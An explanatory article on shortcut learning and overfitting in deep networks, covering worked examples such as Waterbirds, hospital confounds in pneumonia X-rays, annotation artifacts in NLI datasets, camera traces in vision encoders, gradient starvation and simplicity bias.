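# Shortcut learning and overfitting in deep networks: why models fail outside their training data and are hard to audit

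## What overfitting and shortcut learning are

Overfitting and shortcut learning are two ways a machine-learning model can do well on its training examples and badly elsewhere. An overfitted model has learned details of those examples that do not carry over even to new examples from the same source. A model that has learned a shortcut does well on new examples from the same source but fails when the source changes, because it relies on a cue that accompanied the right answer in the training data but does not do so everywhere. Shortcut learning is harder to find because models are usually tested on examples from the same source as the training data.

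### Training and testing a network

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, arranged in layers. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a score for each possible label. To train it, a developer collects examples that already carry the right label and chooses a loss function, which gives a large number when the network's output is far from the label and a small one when it is close. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would lower the average loss. It moves all the parameters a small step that way and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. For n training examples x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, a network f with parameters θ and a loss ℓ, training looks for the θ that minimises

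(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It weights every example equally and has no term for how the network reaches its answers, so the network can use any property of the input that lowers the average loss.

A network could in principle lower its average error by memorizing its training examples, so developers use a *held-out test*. They shuffle the examples, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest. Statisticians call this an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed", because the random split means both parts come from the same source and share its quirks. Data from a source that differs systematically from the training data are *out of distribution*.

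### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It had three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller than the stars. The network could therefore classify the training pictures correctly using any of at least three features: shape, the number of white pixels, or location. All three also work on the held-out test set, because a random split reproduces the same positions and sizes.

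The network did very well on held-out pictures, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures in which location no longer predicted the category. It had learned to rely on location and had no *fallback*, a second valid feature to use once location failed.

The training data give no grounds for calling the network's rule a mistake, although a person would have gone by shape. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by members of the same team, points out that location and shape are both valid solutions under the training setup, so the setup gives no reason to expect one over the other. The two features have the same *predictivity*, meaning they indicate the label equally reliably. They may still differ in *availability*, meaning how easily the network can extract them, which depends partly on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which scans the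 whole picture with the same small filters, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

Moving the objects around exposes only a rule based on location. A network that counted white pixels would have passed the same test as long as the stars stayed larger than the moons, so a tester would have to randomise the sizes to catch it. A *stress test* changes the inputs in a known way to check one required behaviour, and it can detect reliance only on the cues that somebody thought to vary.

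### Four classes of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four classes, each contained in the one before.

The widest class contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The rule "answer *star* whenever there is a white pixel" fails even on the training set, because moons also contain white pixels. The next class, inside the first, contains the rules that solve the training set. Those that solve nothing more are the overfitting solutions, and the extreme case would be a table that lists each training picture with its label. *Memorisation* means getting a training example right through details unique to it, as such a table does. A still narrower class contains the rules that also pass the held-out test, including location and pixel counting. A rule that passes this test but fails out of distribution is a shortcut. The innermost class is the intended solution,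 here shape, which still works when the objects move or change size.

Overfitting shows up as a gap between training accuracy and held-out accuracy. A shortcut produces no such gap, because the cue the model relies on is as common in the held-out examples as in the training examples, so a developer can't detect it from those two numbers alone. More data from the same source will usually reduce overfitting, but the new examples will contain the same cue.

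Many researchers use the word "overfitting" more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and observed that researchers apply the word to any model that relies on a correlation that does not hold at test time. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, apply it to an older, non-neural image classifier that recognised horses mainly by a source tag on the photographs. In the stricter vocabulary, this classifier had learned a shortcut. Both it and a deep network that relied on the horse and its rider had excellent test accuracy, so the held-out test could not distinguish the two models, which researchers call underspecification.

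The title of that paper refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. The horse answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when it could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when it could not. Machine-learning researchers now call it "Clever Hans" behaviour when a model reaches right answers through cues nobody meant it to use.

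### The cow on the beach

The standard example in photographs is a cow on grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three pictures of cows with labels from a commercial image-recognition service. The service labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow", and its labels for a third picture, also by the water, included "mammal" but not "cow". If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model can score well on "cow" by detecting grass.

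Later writers, including Bell and Wang, often retell this as the story of a classifier that separates cows from camels by the colour of the ground. Beery and colleagues' three photographs are an illustration. Their measurements come from camera traps, which are motion- or heat-triggered cameras fixed in one spot. They trained a classifier on animals photographed at ten locations. It mislabelled 19% of test images from those locations and 41% of images from other locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double, so the scenery around the animal is not the whole explanation. Light and camera also change from site to site.

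Background still affects recent models, though not always in the direction the cow example suggests. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports tests of two models that handle pictures and text together. Masking out the background lowered object recognition from 91% to 76% in InternVL but raised it from 62% to 71% in LLaVA.

### Features, groups and worst-group accuracy

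A *core feature* is a property of the input that predicts the right answer wherever the model is meant to work, such as the cow's body. A *shortcut feature*, or spurious feature, predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably in use, as grass does. A *spurious correlation* is the statistical link between a shortcut feature and the label.

To measure how far a network depends on such a link, researchers need data in which they control it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching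 background and 5% on the other. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Sagawa and colleagues give the size of the smallest group, and the other sizes can be estimated from the split.

| Bird | Background | Training images | Background and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | about 3,500 | agree (majority group) |
| Waterbird | Water | about 1,060 | agree (majority group) |
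| Landbird | Water | about 180 | disagree (minority group) |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | disagree (minority group) |

A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and 95% of any held-out images drawn in the same proportions, but wrong on every minority image. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

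Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds using ordinary ERM. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. They also trained the network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the label was blond or dark hair and the shortcut feature was gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, which is lower than random guessing would achieve.

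Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds test set splits each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues did this to have enough minority images to measure, and they could do it because they had made the images themselves. They then computed average accuracy by weighting the groups by their training proportions. Measuring worst-group accuracy always requires someone to identify the cue in advance, because the groups are defined by it.

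The other detail complicates the division between overfitting and shortcuts. In training, the network classified every group perfectly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy fell by less than three points between training and test, which suggests little overfitting, but its accuracy on the worst group fell by forty. The network overfitted badly on that group, which was too small to affect the average much. The perfect training accuracy also means that the network cannot have used the background alone, because the background gives the wrong answer for those 56 birds. It must have used something else to classify them, and that generalized poorly to new waterbirds on land.

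### What makes a correlation spurious

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines shortcuts relative to a task. The intended way of solving the task makes some input features relevant. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. If the task is to identify birds, for example, the forest behind a bird is a spurious feature. If the developer wanted to sort the same pictures by habitat, the forest would be relevant and the bird's appearance would be spurious.

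*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, an earlier survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), gives a more formal definition. Each example has a label y and an attribute a that is "non-predictive" of y. The spurious correlation is the association between the two, and the pairs (y, a) form the groups. The same attribute appears with more than one label, which fits Waterbirds well. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can also be perfect, and that its strength should not decide whether it is spurious. The stars and moons example supports their objection, because location was a shortcut even though it predicted the category in training without exception, leaving no minority groups.

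*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the enlarged version of that survey, calls such features spurious because their link with the label tends to change when real-world data shift. This stability criterion mostly picks out the same cues as relevance, but not always. Waterbirds do spend their time near water, so for a camera that never leaves one lake, the background might remain a dependable guide for years. It would still be spurious by the relevance criterion but not by the stability criterion, which is more useful for anyone who wants to know whether a model will fail in use. Bell and Wang give a similar example from outside machine learning. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other quite well even though neither causes the other.

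In statistics, "spurious" ordinarily means non-causal, but only 12 of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang reviewed used it in a causal sense. In 44% of the papers, a correlation counted as spurious if it did not generalise to unseen data, and in 36% if it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller numbers used the word for correlations that were harmful or that a human would not use. Bell and Wang add that papers using the generalisation criterion rarely specify the conditions to which a model should generalise, although no correlation holds under every possible change of conditions. Nobody can sort a model's cues into core features and shortcuts until its developer has stated where it is meant to work.

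## How misleading cues get into training data

Sagawa and colleagues deliberately paired birds with backgrounds when they made Waterbirds. In most datasets, such links are unintended and come from where the examples originate and how people record and label them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two origins. A *world-induced* correlation also exists outside the dataset, like the one between waterbirds and water. A *sampling-induced* correlation exists only in the dataset, for example when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Better data collection can remove the signature, but even a perfectly representative sample would show most waterbirds on water.

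### Hospitals with different disease rates

Medical datasets often combine images from several hospitals, and the share of patients with a given disease differs between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the consequences in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120 X-rays, of which 1.2% were labeled "pneumonia". Mount Sinai Hospital supplied 42,396, of which 34.2% had that label, and a network of hospitals in Indiana supplied 3,807, of which 1.0% had it. The researchers trained a convolutional network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images or on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

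They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

| Training images | New patients, same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
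| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

When Zech and colleagues tested on each hospital's patients separately, the network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. It scores much higher than the others in the first column because the pooled test also compares patients at one hospital with patients at the other, and those comparisons are easy for any model that can tell the hospitals apart.

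Suppose hospital A takes 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 show pneumonia, and hospital B takes 3,000, of which 30 do. A rule based only on the hospital gives every X-ray from A a high score and every X-ray from B a low one. Pairing each of the 330 X-rays that show pneumonia with each of the 3,670 that don't gives 1,211,100 pairs.

| With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
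| From A | From B | 300 × 2,970 = 891,000 | right |
| From A | From A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | tie |
| From B | From B | 30 × 2,970 = 89,100 | tie |
| From B | From A | 30 × 700 = 21,000 | wrong |

AUC = (891,000 + ½ · 299,100) / 1,211,100 ≈ 0.86

A rule that gives every patient at a hospital the same score has an AUC of 0.5 within that hospital. Zech and colleagues applied such a rule to their pooled test images from two hospitals and obtained an AUC of 0.861.

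A network can exploit the base rates only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. A second network identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided each image in a sample from NIH into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

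To isolate the effect of the base rates, the researchers then assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana than the networks trained on either one alone. The clearest harm from pooling was that the test score greatly overstated how well the network could read an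 X-ray.

Taking all the images from one hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

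### Traces of a human decision

Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. A network that uses signs of a portable scanner is therefore partly copying an earlier human judgment that the patient was seriously ill.

Chest tubes are a similar cue. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, so tubes are common in the NIH X-rays that carry this diagnosis, and they are easier to spot than the collapse. Zech and colleagues point out that a network relying on such a cue might generalise well, since doctors in many hospitals follow the same practice. It could still miss a collapsed lung in patients who have just arrived at an emergency department, who have no tube yet and most need the diagnosis. Testing the network at another hospital would not necessarily reveal this failure.

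Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, and this ink can mislead a network trained to detect melanoma. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of one such network, which was approved as a medical device in Europe. The test used photographs of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, taken first without ink and then with it. The network's specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with it, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. The network caught all 23 melanomas with ink, one more than without, because the ink raised its scores for benign moles and melanomas alike.

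The lesions were the same in both sets of photographs, so the ink must have caused most of the difference. The researchers suggest that the network learned to respond to ink because ink may have been more common around the melanomas in its roughly 120,000 training images, but they did not measure this. When they cropped the photographs closely around each lesion, specificity rose to 97.2%, well above its level on the unmarked, uncropped pictures, so something else around the lesion, or the lesion's size in the frame, probably misled the network too.

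### Recording equipment

Photographers, like hospitals, use different equipment. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of the camera in the output of 47 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use for classification or search. They trained a simple classifier to predict the camera's manufacturer from those numbers. People photograph different things with different cameras, so the classifier might have succeeded by recognising the subject. To prevent this, the researchers masked the central 95% of every image, leaving too little for the encoders to recognise the content.

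With nine manufacturers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained on images and captions together, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and more than 30% of the time with some. The camera also affected which unmasked pictures had similar encodings. In one version of CLIP, 70% of the ten images closest to a given photograph came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 53% to 59% in five other encoders.

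In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) traced this sensitivity to links between subject and equipment in the training data. They sorted the captions of about 40 million web images, whose files still recorded the camera settings, into 6,238 topics. Photographs about football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and exposure times differed between birds and kitchens. Photographers have good reasons for these choices, so the correlations are at least partly world-induced.

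The researchers then created their own link between JPEG compression and image category in a 1,000-category version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They defined 22 compression settings and randomly assigned one to each category. Each training image received its category's setting with probability p, and otherwise a random one. At p = 0, the setting carries no information about the image's content. At p = 1, it narrows the category down to about 45 of the 1,000, although a person would hardly notice any difference between the pictures.

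As p rose to high values, the network became less accurate on the original test images but more accurate on test images compressed by the same rule, so a held-out test set from the altered dataset would have shown an improvement. The network's internal representations also became more informative about resizing, camera manufacturer and lens aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. It had apparently become more sensitive to pixel-level detail in general.

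With ordinary training data the effect is much smaller. Stojnić and colleagues used a network trained on unaltered ImageNet to classify test images by finding the most similar labelled images. They compared two contrived conditions. In one, the labelled images of the right category had the same compression as the test image; in the other, those of all the wrong categories did. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points, and by 4.2 points when they varied resizing instead. These traces can change a model's answers, but they affected that network less than the content of the picture did.

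### The habits of annotators

Labeling can also introduce misleading cues, especially when the labelers write the examples too. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or might be true (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, online workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

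In natural language inference, the hypothesis alone should not be enough to work out the answer. But Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that never saw the premise (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It labeled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with premises from several genres, it got 52% to 54% right, compared with 35%. The problem is common in this field. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which models that saw only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

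To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label, which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The words with high values showed habits that workers had adopted to write quickly. To contradict a caption, they used "nobody" or "no", or described somebody sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For a neutral hypothesis, they added an adjective or a purpose. For entailment, they made the caption vaguer, turning a dog into an animal or an exact number into "at least". Length was also a cue, since half of all SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field. The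 entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick".

Each example can still be correct on its own. A worker who writes that nobody is in the field has written a valid contradiction, but "nobody" appears too often with that label. This makes the cues hard to remove. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in entailed and neutral hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing such words across the labels.

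Another remedy is to have annotators write hypotheses meant to fool an existing model, as *Adversarial NLI* (2019) did over three rounds of collection. A model trained on those hypotheses alone was right on 51% of the test examples from the first round and about 42% of those from the other two. Both figures are above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, but well below the SNLI figure.

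Replacing the annotators with language models made the cues stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) nearly the same instructions as the SNLI workers. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses correctly labeled 86% to 96% of the model-written examples, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. The models' hypotheses were also more repetitive than the workers'. "Swimming in a pool" occurs over 10,000 times among the roughly 134,000 training hypotheses from GPT-4, mostly in contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered, whereas most developers who generate data this way check or filter it first.

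### Cues that people cannot see

People can find ink or the word "nobody" if they look, but compression traces are much harder to notice. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that there may be many other predictive patterns that people cannot see at all. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give the wrong answer. In a well-known case, a faint pattern added to a picture of a panda made a network label it a gibbon.

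In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. (2019) trained a network normally and then produced adversarial examples, which are images altered to make the network misclassify them. For example, a picture of a dog might be altered so that the network labelled it "cat". The researchers kept "cat" as its label, so the resulting dataset looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a second network on this dataset alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs. It labelled them correctly far more often than chance, although it had never seen a correctly labelled picture. The faint patterns in the altered dog pictures must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats. In another experiment, the researchers built a dataset without such fragile patterns. Networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary held-out images, as expected if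 the patterns carry useful information.

Wallace (2019) objected that the wrong labels came from the first network, so the second might have just copied what the first had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only the fragile patterns could have passed the information on. Their reply seems right, but it shows only that the patterns predict the label in this collection of photographs, not that they are features of cats. The patterns could equally come from how people took, stored or processed the pictures.

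Some misleading cues are *artefacts*, which are systematic, repeatable patterns that arise when an instrument or a processing step interacts with the world. They are neither random noise nor a property of the object. In signal processing, for example, the Gibbs phenomenon occurs when engineers approximate a signal with a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves. The sum overshoots near the jump, however many waves they add. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. It might help a program that measures the rhythm of a heartbeat, yet cause a serious mistake in one that sets the voltage of a pacemaker. An artefact can be useful or harmful depending on the task, and people can use it safely only once they understand where it comes from.

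Some patterns that people cannot recognise are worth keeping. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the reverse of the Clever Hans case, in which a network succeeds through features that generalise well but that no human has a concept for. Boge's main example of success exceeding human understanding is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, two-thirds of its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements, but biologists had not learned from it how a protein's sequence determines its shape.

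Researchers have two main ways to tell an artefact from real information. The first is to look for the conditions that produce the pattern. Early image generators, for instance, left faint checkerboards in their pictures until engineers traced these to one step in how the networks enlarged an image and changed that step. The second is to train very different kinds of model on the same data and check whether all of them detect the pattern. If they do, it is less likely to be a by-product of one design. However, models trained on the same X-rays are learning from the same hospitals and scanners, so they may all detect a cue that comes from the equipment. To identify that kind of artefact, researchers have to vary the recording and keep the object fixed, as the melanoma researchers did with ink. Ramos and colleagues did the same for cameras by photographing 730 objects and scenes with both a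 smartphone and an older digital camera.

### Whether larger datasets dilute the cues

Collecting more data weakens misleading cues that arise by chance. If a feature is unrelated to the label, their correlation in a random sample of n examples is typically around 1/√n, or about 0.1 for a hundred examples and 0.001 for a million. But a correlation that comes from the collection process, or from the world itself, does not shrink in this way. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, criticised the belief that enormous scale makes a dataset general and objective, and pointed out that the move to huge web collections came with less careful annotation.

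Adding data sources can create a misleading cue. When Zech and colleagues trained on NIH images alone, the hospital's identity was useless for prediction because it was the same for every patient. Adding Mount Sinai images made the dataset over a third larger, but it also made the hospital's identity highly predictive. The effect varied greatly across their five groups, even though the groups were the same size.

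The 2026 results on camera traces are consistent with this. Stojnić and colleagues compared the 1,000-category version of ImageNet with the much larger ImageNet-21k. They measured the association between category and JPEG settings with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association was weak in both datasets but stronger in the larger one (0.067 against 0.047), and networks trained on the larger dataset were consistently more sensitive to compression and camera traces. The datasets also differ in their categories, and the training methods were not quite identical, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

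In a second, better controlled experiment, the researchers drew three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each from the captioned web images. The link between topic and camera settings had a strength of 0.396 in the first subset, 0.255 in the second and 0.166 in the third. Models trained on the first subset were the worst at recognising what was in a picture, and the camera interfered most with their recognition. Models trained on the third recognised content best. Since all three subsets were the same size, the difference came from their composition. More data can help if it weakens the link, as football pictures taken with short lenses would, but a developer has to know about the link to choose such pictures.

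Generated images also have this problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network entirely on synthetic pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality compression. When a classifier used this network to identify which of six compression levels had been applied to a new image, it was right 30% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing and 37% with a network trained on real photographs. The generator had apparently learned to reproduce the traces in its own training photographs, including their links with the subject of the picture.

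## Why training favours the easiest cue

At each step, gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to how steeply the loss changes with it. When several cues predict the label, the model therefore comes to rely early on a cue that strongly affects the output, even if another cue is more reliable. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers that gradient descent can train, shows this effect.

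### One gradient step

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core input always equals y. The shortcut input has size 5 and has the same sign as y in 90% of the examples. The model multiplies the inputs by weights w_c and w_s, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. Multiplying the sum by y gives the margin m, which is positive when the prediction is right:

majority examples: m = w_c + 5·w_s
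minority examples: m = w_c − 5·w_s

The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and the model gives the wrong label a probability of q = 1/(1 + exp(m)). This q also determines how strongly an example pulls on the weights. On average, the pulls are

on w_c: 0.9·q_maj + 0.1·q_min
on w_s: 5 · (0.9·q_maj − 0.1·q_min)

These are the gradients, signed so that a positive number means the weight should rise. When both weights are zero, q is 0.5 for every example, so the gradients are 0.5 for the core input and 2.0 for the shortcut. Each step changes each weight by 0.1 times its gradient.

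| Steps taken | w_c | w_s | Majority margin | Minority margin | Next core gradient | Next shortcut gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.05 | −0.95 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 1.48 | −1.32 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

After one step, the model is right on every majority example and wrong on every minority example. The minority examples only reduce the shortcut's advantage from a factor of 5 to a factor of 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of the same form for the early training of very wide networks. The shortcut is ahead if its strength times (2p − 1) exceeds the strength of the core feature, where p is the shortcut's rate of agreement.

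In this example the lead is temporary. The core input is never wrong, so w_c keeps rising, while the minority examples limit w_s. After about a hundred steps, the minority margin turns positive and the model classifies everything correctly. Until then its average accuracy stays at 90%, and a developer who stopped after fifty steps would have a model that fails on every minority example.

### Gradient starvation

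The core gradient halves within two steps, although the model has hardly begun to use the core input. It falls to 0.25, whereas with the same core weight of 0.08 and no shortcut input it would be 0.48. The gradient is smaller with the shortcut because the model already gets the majority examples mostly right, so they contribute less to the gradient of every weight, including w_c. If the shortcut always agreed with the label, there would be no minority examples to sustain the gradient. The two weights would then grow in a fixed ratio, and the core input would supply only 1/26 of the margin however long training went on.

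*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect, in which frequent features leave too little gradient for the network to learn rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated it with two curved groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly to open a narrow straight gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

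They also proved a general version. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features in the training data, with s₁ the larger, and let z₂ be the trained network's response to the weaker one. If the features are coupled, meaning that examples contain some of both, then

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

so strengthening the first feature weakens the final response to the second. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters. Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature remains valid in use, it can stop the network from learning weak features that would have led to overfitting.

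### Simplicity bias

The shortcut in the worked example was easy to learn because its values were large. A cue can also be easy to learn because a simple rule is enough to use it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the best decision boundary that uses only that feature. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples have high values and all negative ones have low values, and six if the classes alternate in seven bands.

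The tendency of networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature is called *simplicity bias*. In one experiment, four standard image networks learned to classify pairs of small images in which a handwritten 0 always appeared with a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. The networks classified the pairs perfectly using only the digits. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their answers, although one of the same networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

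Relying on the digits did not reduce accuracy on that dataset, because they always predicted the correct label. In another experiment, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of many seven-band features could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature. They reached about 95% on held-out examples and fell to chance when the researchers randomised that feature. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they must have memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature misclassified. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the data, networks of the same sizes reached 100%, so they could learn the bands. Simplicity bias had therefore lowered accuracy even on new data from the same source. Shah and colleagues built these datasets to make the effect visible, and they conjecture that it extends to ordinary data.

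Researchers disagree about how much gradient descent is responsible for networks' preference for simple patterns, known as simplicity bias. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that found this bias in untrained networks with random weights and attributed it to the functions their units compute. Other work points to the training procedure. In a simplified linear network, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first, then the others in turn. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a variant related to the newer optimiser Muon learns them all at the same speed, which removes this form of simplicity bias but may not reduce reliance on shortcuts.

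Batch size may matter too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which computing each training step from all the examples favours shortcuts, while computing it from small random batches favours core features. But when Shah and colleagues varied the batch size, the learning rate and two other settings, their networks still relied on the simple feature.

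### Predictivity and availability

Large values and simple rules both make a feature more available. To separate availability from predictivity, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data in which they could set each independently. For every example they drew a label y and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature, from bell curves centred on y·μ_s and y·μ_c. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches the label, and a larger μ makes it higher. The two features were also correlated with each other. The researchers then combined them into an input of 100 numbers:

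x = α_s · z_s · v_s + α_c · z_c · v_c

Here v_s and v_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c are *amplifications*, which control availability. Multiplying a feature by 64 makes it more prominent in the input but no more reliable. The researchers could also make a feature harder to extract by passing it through layers of a random network, a method they called nesting.

Some use of the shortcut is reasonable, because it carries real information. The researchers therefore compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier. They presented both with a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and recorded each decision ŷ as +1 or −1:

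reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|
shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

A classifier that follows only the shortcut has a reliance of 1, and one that follows only the core feature has a reliance of −1.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. At an amplification ratio of 64, they relied more on a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than on a core feature with 0.90. The optimal classifier for those predictivities gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut, whatever the amplification.

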